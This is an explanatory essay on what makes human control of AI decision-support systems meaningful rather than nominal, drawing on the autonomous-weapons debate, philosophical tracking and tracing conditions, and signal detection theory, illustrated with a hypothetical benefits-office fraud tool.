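# Meaningful human control of AI decision-support systems when advice is uncertain and the AI changes

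## What are AI decision-support systems, and where does the demand for meaningful human control come from?

An AI decision-support system is software that gives a person a classification, a score, a forecast or a recommendation and leaves the final decision to that person. Doctors use these systems in diagnosis, armed forces use them to list possible targets, and welfare agencies use them to select claims for closer review. The operator is the person who receives the output and accepts, changes or rejects it. Meaningful human control is a standard for the operator's part in the decision. It requires control that is informed, timely and effective enough for the outcome to reflect the operator's reasons and for the operator to answer for it.

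The demand for meaningful human control comes from the debate over autonomous weapons, where critics feared that no person would make the decision. Decision support raises a less obvious problem, because a person still makes the decision, at least formally.

A caseworker in a benefits office might review 100 claims a day, after an AI has processed them all and flagged 20 as possible fraud. The caseworker opens each file and either pays the claim or sends it to the fraud investigators. The caseworker makes every decision and can pay a flagged claim or refer an unflagged one, but the flags still affect how much time each claim gets. In a seven-and-a-half-hour day, an even split would allow four and a half minutes per claim. If the caseworker instead spends ten minutes on each flagged claim, those 20 claims take up 44% of the working time, and the other 80 get about three minutes each.

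### Suggesting, deciding and acting

In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, a study for the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, Blanchard and Bruun (2025) distinguish three things decision-support systems do: describe, predict and recommend. In the benefits office, a system describes when it points out that two claims have the same bank account, predicts when it puts the chance of fraud at 30%, and recommends when it advises the caseworker to refer the claim. A single system may do any or all of these.

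An autonomous weapon, by contrast, can identify, select and attack a target without further human input once someone has activated it. People still make decisions about such a weapon, but in advance and in general terms, such as which types of object it may attack. The weapon then applies those decisions to particular objects. With a decision-support system, the user makes the decision in each particular case.

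The line between the two is less firm than the definitions suggest. Blanchard and Bruun give the example of the US Patriot missile system. In manual mode, the system detects and selects a target, and the operator decides whether to engage it. In "auto-fire" mode, the system engages the target independently. The equipment is the same in both modes, but the configuration and orders differ. A change in office procedure can cross the line just as easily. If the benefits office stopped payment on every flagged claim that the caseworker had not opened within a day, the same fraud software would be acting without further human input on those claims.

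A finer description separates the functions that a machine can take over. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) identified four: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Designers can automate each to a different extent. The fraud system might collect tax and payroll records and calculate a score by itself, then propose a referral and leave the caseworker to make it. Parasuraman and colleagues also observed that automation changes human activity rather than merely replacing it. This matters for control because a person who still chooses and carries out the action works with information that the machine has collected and analysed.

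Other scales rank whole systems by how much the machine does. In a paper on aviation, MITRE, a US research organisation, describes five levels that Endsley and Kiris proposed in 1995. At the first level, the system does nothing. At the second, decision support, the system makes suggestions and the human decides and acts. At the third, "consensual" AI, the system decides and acts with the human's agreement. At the fourth, monitored AI, the human can only veto, and the fifth is full automation. Decision support and consensual AI can look identical on screen, because in both a person presses a button marked "accept". A caseworker whose job description specifies decision support is actually working at the consensual level if they accept all 20 flags without reading the files.

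People most often describe human control of AI in terms of a loop. A person is "in the loop" when the system can act only on that person's command. A person "on the loop" watches a system that acts by itself and can step in while it runs. A person "off the loop", or "out of the loop", can influence the operation only through limits set before it starts. Decision support puts the operator in the loop by definition. Boardman and McNeish, in *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle*, a paper from the British defence ministry's research laboratory, warn that these terms oversimplify a complex set of relationships. The terms describe a person's position but not what that person knows or can change.

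### The origin of the phrase

The phrase "meaningful human control" arose from that gap between position and control. In March 2013 a British defence minister promised the House of Lords that "the operation of weapons systems will always be under human control". The following month Article 36, a British group that campaigns on weapons law, welcomed the promise in *Killer Robots* (2013) but asked what it excluded. In a 2011 doctrine note, the Ministry of Defence had called it "only a small technical step" to let an unmanned aircraft fire on the basis of its own sensors, and had said this would be legal if the system properly assessed the principles of the law of war. A human would set the parameters of such a mission too, so a promise of human control, without further detail, could cover almost any weapon.

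Article 36 therefore proposed three requirements. The operator and the planners must have adequate information about the target area, why the system suggested an object as a target, the aims of the mission and the likely effects of the weapon. A human operator must start the attack with a positive action. The people who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the outcome. These requirements had to be met for each individual attack, because if one approval covered a long series of attacks, nobody would consider the circumstances of any of them.

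Article 36's *Structuring debate on autonomous weapons systems* (2013), presented to diplomats in Geneva in November of that year, argued more sharply that having a person in, on or "touching" the loop does not ensure meaningful control. Its example is someone who presses a fire button every time a light comes on and has no other information. Although the memo concerned autonomous weapons, the example also describes decision support at its worst, when a person acts on a machine's advice knowing nothing else.

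The same memo discussed weapons that search an area for the heat signature of a combat vehicle's engine, which a tractor or a school bus may match. Commanders keep some control by limiting the area and duration of the search, so that they can know what else is likely to be there. A fraud model also relies on indirect signs, so the caseworker needs to know which honest claims resemble dishonest ones.

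Article 36 (2014) went on to ask states to make meaningful human control an explicit legal requirement. The fullest early account of its content came two years later from Roff and Moyes (2016), in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*. They started from two premises: that most people find a machine applying force with no human control unacceptable, and that pressing a button at a computer's prompt, without awareness of what one is doing, is not control in any substantial sense. From these they derived four elements:

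- technology that is predictable, reliable and transparent;
- accurate information for the user about the outcome sought, the technology and the context;
- timely human action, with the capacity to intervene in time;
- accountability to a certain standard.

Roff and Moyes also describe control as taking place before, during and after a system's use. Designers, trainers and purchasers shape it beforehand. Operators exercise it during use, but when making a decision they cannot supply what the designers left out. Investigators and courts enforce it afterwards.

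The phrase "meaningful human control" caught on among governments that disagreed about much else. Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems* (2021), credit Article 36 with putting it at the centre of the debate. They give several reasons for its success: people can understand it without technical knowledge, its "constructive ambiguity" lets opposed parties use the same words, and it allowed diplomats to move from arguing about what counts as autonomous to asking what humans ought to do. Just Security, an online forum on law and security, warned that without a clear definition the phrase might be only a pleasant-sounding catchphrase. Article 36 (2016) answered, in effect, that it had always offered the phrase as a way to structure the debate, not to settle it. That is a fair defence of a diplomatic slogan, but it is less help to a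 hospital or benefits office that has to decide what its staff must be able to do.

### The spread to civilian life

The concept of meaningful human control spread beyond weapons mainly through philosophy. In *Meaningful Human Control Over Autonomous Systems* (2018), Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two general conditions for it, tracking (the system responds to the relevant human reasons) and tracing (its outcomes lead back to at least one responsible person), and began to apply them to self-driving cars. Researchers still use the concept to study driving. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026), for example, applies it to partially automated driving.

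In medicine, use of the term "meaningful human control" grew faster than work on defining it. Hille, Hummel and Braun (2023), in *Meaningful Human Control over AI for Health*, searched the literature up to September 2021 and found 42 health-related records that used the term. More than 80% dated from 2019 or later, and 28 discussed the concept in only one or two paragraphs. The reviewers coded 168 passages for details such as who exercises control, when, and for what purpose. Each of these details was missing from most passages; 124, for instance, named no purpose. In more recent work, medical researchers have tried to explain what the concept adds to regulation. *Beyond Algorithmic Oversight* argues that the European Union's AI Act is necessary but insufficient because it addresses whether a system is safe to operate but not what serves the particular patient.

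A similar idea developed separately in the rules of public administration. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation restricts significant decisions "based solely on automated processing". Canada's federal government requires a human to make the final decision when agencies use high-risk AI. Washington State lets agencies use facial recognition in high-impact decisions only if those decisions are subject to "meaningful human review". In each case, having a person involved helps make it permissible to use the software.

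### Why a human decision seemed to be enough

There were reasonable causal and legal grounds for thinking that a formal human decision was enough to ensure meaningful human control. Blanchard and Bruun point out that an autonomous weapon's false identification leads directly to an attack unless something prevents it, whereas a decision-support system's does harm only if a human believes it and acts on it. In law, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) told the United Nations in 2025, the humans who use a system must comply, not the system itself. On that view, commanders may use decision-support tools as long as people still determine whether an attack is lawful, and well-designed tools may even reduce civilian harm.

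Both arguments assume that the person can recognise a bad recommendation and is free to refuse it, which critics now dispute. In February 2026, the AI company Anthropic refused to let its models be used in fully autonomous weapons. *Beyond Anthropic's Red Line* (Villar, 2026) argues that such a red line suggests that a human who authorises the attack is the central safeguard. The law of war, however, requires a judgment about circumstances. A civilian who takes part in fighting loses protection only while doing so, and a profile assembled from phone signals and sensor data may not contain the facts needed to tell whether that is happening now. If the operator receives a finished target and approves it, the approval does not amount to a legal assessment.

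Villar objects to systems that turn data into a ready-made target, but not to those that only present the information they have gathered, which leave the operator free to assess it. This distinction is useful, but Villar draws it too sharply. Whether an operator's approval is meaningful also depends on what else the operator can see and how long they have to look. A caseworker can check a flag against the claimant's whole file if it is open, but not if they see only a name and a score, even if the same model produced the flag in both cases.

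Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) makes a wider criticism, that decision support can over time degrade the human judgment on which legal compliance depends. It attributes this partly to the opacity of machine-learning systems and partly to automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice despite available evidence against it. Blanchard and Bruun fear that the human may become a passive approver. Diplomats have begun to speak of "nominal human control", which Boardman and McNeish explain as including people mainly to satisfy a policy requirement. Such people have little or no influence over the result but may still be blamed for it. These criticisms do not establish how often this happens, which is an empirical question. But they do shift the burden of proof to the organisation, which has to show that the person who signed off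 on a decision had real influence over it.

### Three uncertainties

A NATO research team, whose work Boardman and McNeish summarise, divided human control into six dimensions. Three concern the power to act: freedom of choice, the ability to change the system's behaviour, and time. The other three concern knowledge: understanding the situation, understanding the system, and being able to predict how the system will behave in different circumstances. The team treated all six as matters of degree. The knowledge dimensions suggest three uncertainties that an operator faces, often all at once.

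Suppose the AI flags a claim because the claimant's declared income does not match the payroll records. The caseworker is uncertain about the world, because the claimant may have hidden wages or an employer may have filed the wrong figure. A phone call might settle it. The caseworker is also uncertain whether the AI's flag is right. Even a system with an excellent record makes some mistakes, and that record alone does not show whether this flag is one of them. It helps to know why the AI flagged the claim and how it has done on similar claims.

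Finally, the caseworker may be uncertain whether the AI still works as it did before. Over months of use, the caseworker has learned that its flags about income are usually sound and its flags about addresses usually are not. This holds only if the system has not changed since then, and nothing in the claimant's file can show whether it has. A caseworker who wrongly assumes it is unchanged will judge each flag by the track record of a different system, which makes that judgment unreliable.

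### How an AI's policy can change

The policy of an AI system is the rule it uses to turn inputs into recommendations, including its thresholds. Suppose the fraud system gives every claim a score from 0 to 100 and flags those that score 70 or more. Its policy is the scoring method and the cut-off. A policy change is any change in that rule or in how well the rule fits the world. It can happen in four ways, shown here with invented figures.

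| Kind of change | What happens | In the benefits office |
|---|---|---|
| New model version | The supplier or the office replaces the model | A claim that scored 74 on Friday scores 61 on Monday |
| Continued learning | The system adjusts itself as new data come in | Each flag that caseworkers reject slightly lowers the scores of similar claims |
| New threshold | Someone moves the cut-off and leaves the scores alone | The cut-off falls from 70 to 60, and daily flags rise from 20 to 35 |
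| Drift in the data | The rule stays the same while the world moves | More claimants take irregular work, and honest claims begin to resemble old frauds |

The caseworker would probably notice the new threshold, because the system would flag more claims. The other changes are easier to miss. A new model may still flag 20 claims a day, but a different 20. Continued learning has no single date that anyone could announce. Drift happens without any change to the software, so an update log would not record it. One known limit of AI, according to Blanchard and Bruun, is that systems tend to fail outside the environments they were designed for. They add that users sometimes notice the faults only after significant harm.

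Predictability was the first item on Roff and Moyes's list, and they noted that it depends on the context as well as the machine. A caseworker may therefore have meaningful control in January and lose much of it by June, even with the same training, authority and 20 flags a day.

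## What makes human control meaningful rather than nominal?

The requirements from the weapons debate, such as accurate information, time to act and accountability, describe what a person in control usually has. They do not explain why these things amount to control, or how to recognise someone who formally has them but still controls nothing. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven offered an explanation in *Meaningful Human Control Over Autonomous Systems*, adapting a philosophical theory of when people are responsible for their own actions. Much later work builds on their explanation.

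### From responsibility to control

In 1998 the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza proposed that people are responsible for an action when they have "guidance control" over it. Their theory is compatibilist, meaning that people can be responsible even though their decisions have causes. In this theory, responsibility depends on the process that led to the action.

That process must respond to reasons, meaning that in a sufficiently wide range of circumstances the person would recognise a strong reason to act differently and act on it. An agoraphobic may know that they ought to help someone in trouble in the street and still be unable to leave the house. The process must also be the person's own. People make it their own by understanding that their decisions affect the world and that others may fairly praise or blame them for the effects. Someone who settles an important matter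 by tossing a coin has knowingly adopted a random procedure and remains responsible for the outcome.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven applied this theory to machines by treating the people, software and interfaces together as the process that leads to an action. They adapted responsiveness to reasons into the tracking condition and ownership into the tracing condition.

Tracking requires the joint system to respond to the human moral reasons that matter in the circumstances. The term comes from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, in which a belief counts as knowledge only if it would have been different had the facts been different. Suppose a person uses a method M to find out whether P is true. M tracks P if two conditionals hold:

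- if P were false, M would not indicate P;
- if P were true, M would indicate P.

An image classifier trained to tell wolves from huskies shows how a system can fail this test and still give correct answers. Most of its wolf pictures had snow in the background, and it had learned to detect the snow. It would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf. A system that works with probabilities can still pass if it is reliable enough for its purpose, though someone has to decide how reliable that is. Besides getting the facts right, the system must change its behaviour when the relevant people's reasons change.

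Tracing requires at least one person, among those who design or use the system, to meet two requirements. They must understand, or be in a position to understand, what the system can do and what effects it may have, and they must understand that others may legitimately hold them to account for those effects. Tracing fails if no single person meets both requirements. For example, the programmers of a weapon may know its limits but assume that commanders will answer for its use, while the commanders accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon. The same could happen in the benefits office if the supplier's engineers know that the fraud model misjudges people with irregular work, but the caseworkers who sign the decisions do not.

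People can also be responsible because of their earlier choices. A drunk driver who can no longer control the car is still responsible because they chose to drink. By the same logic, operators have a duty to check beforehand whether a system will let them do what they ought to do, and designers have a duty to make that check possible. If the operator had no fair chance to find a fault, the people who built or maintained the system may be responsible.

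### The caseworker who decides and the caseworker who signs

Suppose the caseworker phones the employer about the claim that the AI flagged for a mismatch between income and payroll records, and the employer admits entering one month's wages twice. The caseworker pays the claim. Tracking holds here even though the flag was wrong, because the outcome depended on whether there were hidden wages. If the employer had confirmed that there were, the caseworker would have referred the claim. Tracing also holds if the caseworker knows which kinds of flag are often mistaken and expects to defend the decision on appeal.

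A second caseworker receives a list of 20 names and scores and refers all 20. No claim reaches the investigators without this caseworker's click, so the caseworker is causally linked to every referral. But *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* explains that tracking depends less on causal links than on whether the system's behaviour varies with the reasons and goals of the people who control it. Here it does not, because the claim would still have gone to the investigators if the hidden wages had been a clerical error. Even if 18 of the 20 referrals prove justified, that accuracy comes from the software, and the caseworker did nothing to protect the other two claimants.

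This caseworker also fails the tracing condition, because they know whose name is on the decision but not what the score is based on. Someone can fail it without being careless. *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* (Kozlovski, 2025) discusses Herbert, a hiring executive who rejects an applicant on the advice of an accredited AI system. The advice results from a bias against Black women, but the system gives no reasons and Herbert has good grounds to trust it. He knows that he is rejecting an applicant but not that he is discriminating.

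The office as a whole might still satisfy tracing. A manager may know the model's error rate, have chosen to accept it and be ready to answer for it, and tracing requires only one such person anywhere in the chain. The office could meet the condition with no caseworkers at all, which makes it a poor test of whether the caseworker's review is worth anything.

Meaningful control does not guarantee a good outcome. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that a commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack has meaningful control of it. A benefits office that investigated honest people to frighten them away could also be in full control, and its managers would be to blame because they had that control.

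### Four properties to design for

Tracking and tracing do not specify what a software team should build. Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021) derived from them four properties that are more practical in *Meaningful human control*, using self-driving cars and AI-based hiring as examples.

The system should have an explicit domain of use. Car engineers already specify the roads, weather and traffic in which an automated car can operate. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues add moral limits, so the domain also covers where the system ought to operate. The benefits office might decide that its tool may score only people with one employer and complete payroll records, and that a score may prompt a check but never stop a payment. The software would not score anyone else. Some boundaries will stay unclear because people disagree about values, so staff need to know when they may depart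 from them.

People and software should also have compatible representations of the task and of each other's limits. In hiring, applicants, employers and an algorithm may all use different definitions of "competence". In the benefits office, the same problem arises with "fraud". If the supplier trained the model on past referrals, a high score means a claim resembles those that earlier caseworkers found suspicious, but the caseworker may read it as the probability that the claimant lied. The tool should show what the score measures and let the caseworker enter facts the model lacks, such as the employer's correction.

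A person's responsibility should not exceed their authority, and their authority should not exceed their ability. A hiring manager who has the final word but merely signs off the AI's recommendations has authority without the ability to use it. The ability to check an AI's advice includes having the time to do so. Suppose a caseworker has seven and a half hours to review 100 claims, 20 of which the AI has flagged. If checking each flag takes a 15-minute phone call, the flagged claims take five hours, which leaves less than two minutes for each of the other 80. An office that cannot accept this has to reduce the workload or stop blaming the caseworker for errors that only a phone call would reveal.

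Finally, there should be explicit links between what the AI does and the people responsible for it. Anyone who makes a decision with moral consequences, including a design decision, should be aware of their responsibility at the time. An investigator should also be able to find the human decisions that led to any outcome. The fraud tool would have to record the model version, the cut-off, who approved them, what the caseworker saw and why the caseworker decided as they did. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues acknowledge that this requirement may be stricter than the original tracing condition, but without such records nobody could check whether that condition is met. However, a log of clicks shows only who decided, not whether they thought about the case.

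All four properties are matters of degree. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues consider them necessary but not sufficient, so a system that completely lacks one is not under meaningful human control. They do not say how much of each is enough, which in their view depends on context.

### A legal version, an engineering version and the charge of vagueness

The lack of any threshold strengthens the complaint that the concept is too vague to guide anyone. Kwik (2022) tries to answer that complaint in *A Practicable Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*.

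Kwik collected what states, campaign groups and scholars had said about meaningful human control between 2013 and 2021, and concluded that the concept seemed vague mainly because everyone had presented separate lists of requirements. Sorted by theme and put in order, the requirements form a sequence of steps for the "deployer", the person who decides to use a weapon:

1. Awareness: the deployer learns how the system works, what the setting is like and how the two will interact.
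2. Weaponeering: the deployer decides whether to use the system at all.
3. Context control: the deployer restricts its tasks, targets, area and operating time.
4. Prediction: awareness and context control together allow the deployer to foresee the likely effects.
5. Accountability: the deployer can fairly answer for the result, having had the knowledge and made the choices that caused it.

A strength in one step can make up for a weakness in another. For example, a commander who finds a system hard to understand can restrict its use more tightly.

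In the benefits office, the deployer is the manager who introduced the fraud software. Kwik describes the decision whether to use a system as the most powerful form of control, and the manager makes that decision before the first flag reaches a caseworker. The sequence therefore describes the manager's control well but hardly describes the caseworker's control.

In *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, Calvert (2025) spreads control over many more people. Calvert, a transport researcher at Delft University of Technology, reviewed work on defence, automated driving and healthcare and derived principles for any autonomous system. Calvert keeps tracking and tracing, and distinguishes "proximal" control, by those close to the operation, from "distal" control, by designers, regulators and society. Calvert also calls for clear roles for human and machine,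 wide involvement of the people affected, evaluation before and after deployment, and updates to both the technology and the users' training. A final principle, redundancy, was new to the theory. In the benefits office, it could mean having a second caseworker re-examine a sample of the claims that the system did not flag.

Calvert criticises Kwik for concentrating on the operator and leaving out everyone else with influence. This is slightly unfair, because Kwik focuses on the deployer and deliberately covers only the operational phase. But the criticism matters for decision support, where the supplier, the manager and the caseworker each control a different part of the outcome. Calvert's own principles include everyone but do not settle how much each person must do. Calvert also says healthcare has no explicit framework because a support system always has a clear human controller in charge.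 Being in charge is not enough to make control meaningful, since the second caseworker was in charge and referred all 20 claims unread.

Kwik only partly answers the charge that meaningful human control is a vague idea. Because Kwik looked for common ground among sources, the resulting agreement leaves out one of the hardest questions, whether a person must be able to supervise and intervene while the system operates. This was the only requirement that some sources actively opposed, and Kwik left it unresolved.

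Even so, the concept can help identify nominal control. One can ask a caseworker which fact in the file would have changed the decision, and ask the office who knows where the model fails and expects to be held responsible for those failures. If no fact would have changed the decision and the office can name nobody, the control is nominal. The concept does not set a minimum review time per claim or a healthy rate of disagreement with the AI. Researchers have since proposed numerical measures of how much a human contributes to a decision, and legislators have written their own tests into statutes.

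### Whose reasons should count

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven left open whose reasons a system should track, as long as the reasons are human. They could be the operator's, a designer's or a legislature's, and in the benefits office these may conflict. The caseworker wants to clear the queue by five o'clock, the manager wants to reduce losses to fraud, and the legislature wants eligible people to receive their money.

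In *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, Veluwenkamp (2022) proposed that tracking should concern only normative reasons, which are good reasons for acting, and not people's actual motives. This would exclude the caseworker's hurry. Kozlovski objects with the case of a gambling addict who tells a self-driving car to go to a casino, where the passenger will gamble away a child's college fund. The reason for the trip is terrible, but it is far from clear that the car should refuse.

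Giulio Mecacci and Santoni de Sio proposed a different solution, which Kozlovski also examines. They rank reasons by how closely those reasons influence the system's behaviour. The system may act on a close reason only if it does not conflict with a more distant one. In their example, a driver takes manual control of an automated car and then fails to slow down for an obstruction. The car takes back control because safety is the more distant reason. By this rule, the aims of benefits law would override the caseworker's wish to finish early. The rule helps less when two distant aims conflict, such as preventing fraud and paying people promptly.

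Kozlovski argues that reasons often fail to settle a choice. They may make several options acceptable without making one best or all of them equally good. The philosopher Joseph Raz gave the example of choosing between a career in law and one as a clarinettist. More data or computing power would not help, because there is no common unit for comparing the two.

Suppose the investigators can take one more claim today and must choose between a small fraud that is almost certain and a large one that is doubtful. Scores of 74 and 71 appear to decide the matter, but only because someone chose how to weigh size against certainty. A decision-support system that always produces a ranking hides such cases from its user. As one remedy, Kozlovski discusses having the software detect these cases and pass them to a person. If they are common, this would make the software much less useful. That loss of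 usefulness seems acceptable for decision support, because a person is already there to make the choice and the software could still list the considerations on each side.

### Whether control must come at the moment of decision

Kwik's sources disagree about whether a human must take part in real time. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven think this is unnecessary, at least in principle, because a person can control an outcome from a distance in space and time. Wood (2026), in *Autonomous and AI-Enabled Systems*, builds on this position to defend weapons that nobody supervises after launch.

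Wood argues that requiring direct human control over every attack would in effect ban autonomous weapons, and would also rule out anti-missile defences that armed forces have used for decades. In Wood's view, people can instead exercise control by setting limits beforehand. Wood imagines an anti-tank weapon with radar, acoustic and seismic sensors that can tell a tank from a car but not from a bulldozer. A commander who knows this can keep it away from farms and building sites, launch it at night when farmers are indoors, confine it to a small area and set it to deactivate after an hour. Nobody watches it select a target, but the commander has already excluded most of the ways it could go wrong. Wood borrows Sean Welsh's distinction between the "policy loop", in which people define the rules, and the "firing loop", in which the weapon carries them out, and holds that meaningful control requires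 people only in the policy loop.

Wood also disputes the tracking condition, using the example of a thermostat. Its owner sets it to 72°F and forgets that a colleague who falls ill in cold rooms is coming to visit. The thermostat cannot respond to this moral reason for a warmer room, but the owner still controls it and has merely been forgetful. The example refutes the idea that a device must itself recognise moral reasons. It is a weaker objection to tracking as a condition on the joint system of owner and thermostat, which can respond to the colleague's illness if the owner remembers it.

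Wood assumes that users know the system well enough to foresee what it will do, and explicitly excludes systems that continue to learn in the field. If a system's policy changes, its existing limits may no longer be suitable.

### When the judgement itself is offloaded

Wood is much more critical of decision support, calling it an archetype of a "will-offloading" system, which leads its user to hand over the deciding. A "will-extending" system, by contrast, carries out what its user has already decided. A commander has to think about targets, bystanders and limits before launching an autonomous weapon, whereas an analyst using AI decision support sees the machine's recommendation first, and it may shape their view before they begin to think. If the analyst defers to it, no human has made a real moral choice, even though a human approved the strike. An unsupervised autonomous weapon could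 therefore be under better human control than a targeting tool operated by a person.

The second caseworker, who refers all 20 claims, fits this description. But the manager set that system's threshold and purpose, much as a commander sets a weapon's limits, so the software may be extending the manager's will. Wood answers this objection by saying that the two cases differ in kind, because the person who deploys a weapon must consider the full context of the engagement. This overstates the difference, since a commander who orders the destruction of every armoured vehicle in a map square has not considered any particular vehicle, and a manager may have studied the model's errors carefully. The two differ instead in how much they can foresee, because one hour in a small area is far more predictable than a year of claims from a whole city.

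In decision support, then, limits set beforehand can deal with the types of error that someone can anticipate. A manager who knows that the model misjudges people with irregular work can exclude them from scoring. No such limit would have caught the employer's mistake of entering the wages twice, because nobody knew of it until the caseworker phoned. When the right decision depends on facts that the system does not have, someone must look for them when the decision is being made.

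Wood grants that not every decision-support system offloads the will, and that design and training make a large difference. How a person uses the system also makes a large difference. A caseworker who suspects that two claims share a bank account, and has the software search for others, is using it to carry out their own decision. A caseworker who reads the file before looking at the software's flag has their own judgement to compare with it, while one who sees the flag first may read the file only to confirm it. Wood cites research on automation bias and framing to support the general worry that decision-support systems offload the will, but does not measure how often their users defer.

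A person can rely on a machine without losing control. In Fischer and Ravizza's theory, someone who knowingly tosses a coin is responsible for the result. A caseworker who has learned from past cases that flags for shared bank accounts are almost always right may decide to accept those quickly and spend more time on income flags. That caseworker has judged when to trust the system and can defend that judgement, unlike one who accepts every flag because disagreeing takes longer.

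## How should an operator weigh advice when both the person and the AI may be wrong?

A caseworker who accepts some kinds of flag quickly and checks others slowly can be fully in control, but only if they rely on each kind to the right extent. Signal detection theory, a mathematical account of decisions on unclear evidence, offers a way to work out that extent. It models the person and the AI as two imperfect detectors examining the same case.

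### Two overlapping distributions

Suppose the caseworker could score every file by how suspicious it looks. Fraudulent claims would score higher on average, but some honest people keep terrible records and some fraudsters keep neat ones, so the scores for honest and fraudulent claims would form two overlapping bell curves. If a file falls in the overlap, the caseworker cannot tell from its score alone whether the claim is fraudulent.

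*Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019) describes a detector by two quantities. The first, detection sensitivity, depends on how far the evidence for true cases differs from the evidence for false ones. If the strength of evidence is drawn as one bell curve for each group, sensitivity, written d' ("d prime"), is the distance between the centres of the curves in standard deviations. At a d' of 0 the curves coincide and the detector does no better than chance. The second quantity, the response criterion, is the cut-off, or the amount of evidence the detector requires before it flags a case. With the cut-off halfway between the centres, a detector with a d' of 1 catches 69% of true cases and wrongly flags 31% of false ones, while one with a d' of 2.3 catches 87% and wrongly flags 13%.

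A stricter criterion produces fewer false alarms but misses more fraud, and a laxer one does the opposite. Only higher sensitivity can reduce both kinds of error at once. If the benefits office lowers the AI's cut-off from 70 to 60, it changes the AI's criterion but not its sensitivity. The AI then catches more fraud, but each flag is weaker evidence.

### The best criterion, with and without a flag

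The criterion can be written as a ratio, β (beta). If β is 2, the caseworker refers a claim only when the evidence in the file is at least twice as likely to come from a fraudulent claim as from an honest one. The criterion that gives the best results on average is:

β = ((1 − P) / P) × ((V_TN − V_FP) / (V_TP − V_FN))

- P is the base rate, the share of all claims that are fraudulent;
- V_TN is the value of a true negative (paying an honest claim);
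- V_FP is the value of a false positive (referring an honest claim);
- V_TP is the value of a true positive (referring a fraudulent claim);
- V_FN is the value of a false negative (paying a fraudulent claim).

The first fraction makes the criterion stricter when fraud is rare. The second compares how much it matters to judge an honest claim correctly with how much it matters to judge a fraudulent one correctly. In an experiment by Douer and Meyer, 40% of cases were true, and participants gained one point for each correct decision, lost one for a false alarm and lost two for a miss. The best criterion, β, was therefore (0.6/0.4) × (2/3), or 1. If the benefits office thought the penalty for a wrongful referral should be five points instead of one, β would rise to 3. The office has to choose these values because they cannot be derived from statistics. If it doesn't tell its caseworkers what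 they are, each caseworker will apply their own.

A flag from the AI changes the probability that a claim is fraudulent, and therefore the best criterion for referring it. Suppose 40% of claims are fraudulent and the AI flags 87% of fraudulent claims and 13% of honest ones, as one system in the experiment did. Then 82% of flagged claims and 9% of unflagged claims are fraudulent. Substituting these figures for P, with the same payoffs as in the experiment, gives a β of about 0.15 after a flag and 6.7 without one. The caseworker should refer a flagged claim unless the file favours honesty by more than 6.7 to 1, and should refer an unflagged claim only if the file favours fraud by at least 6.7 to 1. Applying one standard to every file would ignore the AI's advice, but the caseworker still has to read flagged files because strong evidence of honesty can outweigh the flag.

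This calculation assumes that the caseworker and the AI have separate evidence. Meyer and Kuchar (2020), in *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids*, make the same assumption and warn that the person and the aid will often share information, which makes the aid less useful. If the caseworker is suspicious because the declared income does not match the payroll records, and the AI flagged the claim for the same reason, the flag adds almost nothing, and treating it as separate evidence would count the mismatch twice.

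### Why the base rate matters

How often a flag is right depends on the AI and on how common fraud is. The table shows what the same AI would do with 10,000 claims in two offices.

| | 40% of claims are fraudulent | 1% of claims are fraudulent |
|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent claims that the AI flags | 3,480 of 4,000 | 87 of 100 |
| Honest claims that the AI flags | 780 of 6,000 | 1,287 of 9,900 |
| Share of flags that are right | 82% | 6% |
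| Share of non-flags that are right | 91% | 99.8% |
| Best criterion (β) after a flag | 0.15 | 9.9 |

The AI is 87% accurate in both offices. But in the second office, where fraud is rare, the 13% of honest claims that it wrongly flags far outnumber the frauds. In the first office, a caseworker should refer a flagged claim unless there is strong evidence of honesty. In the second, they should refer it only if the evidence in the file favours fraud by about ten to one. An operator therefore needs to know the base rate of fraud, as well as the AI's error rates, to judge how likely a flagged claim is to be fraudulent.

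An office can estimate the base rate of fraud from the number of flags if it trusts the supplier's error rates. This AI would flag about 43 claims in every 100 at a base rate of 40%, and about 14 at a base rate of 1%. An average of 20 flags a day implies nine or ten fraudulent claims, so the caseworker should expect only about 41% of flags to be right. However, the actual error rates may differ from the supplier's, so investigating a random sample of both flagged and unflagged claims is safer. Past referrals are a poor substitute because they include only claims that somebody suspected.

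### How people weigh advice

People usually adjust their cut-off in the right direction but not far enough. Douer and Meyer had 60 students judge whether rectangles came from a longer or a shorter set, as a stand-in for inspecting factory products. A red or green light showed a classifier's verdict. Some participants had a sensitivity of 1 and worked with a classifier whose sensitivity was 2.3. Their cut-offs under the red and green lights should have been 3.9 standard deviations apart, but the average gap was only 2.0. Their combined sensitivity was 2.0, lower than the classifier's 2.3, so they would have done better to follow the light and ignore the rectangles.

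Meyer and Kuchar found the same pattern in earlier experiments, along with the opposite mistake of giving too much weight to worthless aids. They also calculated how much an operator can gain from a yes-or-no aid by weighing its advice perfectly. If both have a sensitivity of 1, the combination reaches about 1.3. If the aid's sensitivity is 2 and the operator's is 1, it reaches only 2.06, barely more than the aid alone. An operator who only takes a second look at similar evidence therefore adds little to a much better AI. But operators can raise their sensitivity by gathering other evidence. A caseworker who phones the employer can tell fraud from error on that claim far better than one who only reads the file.

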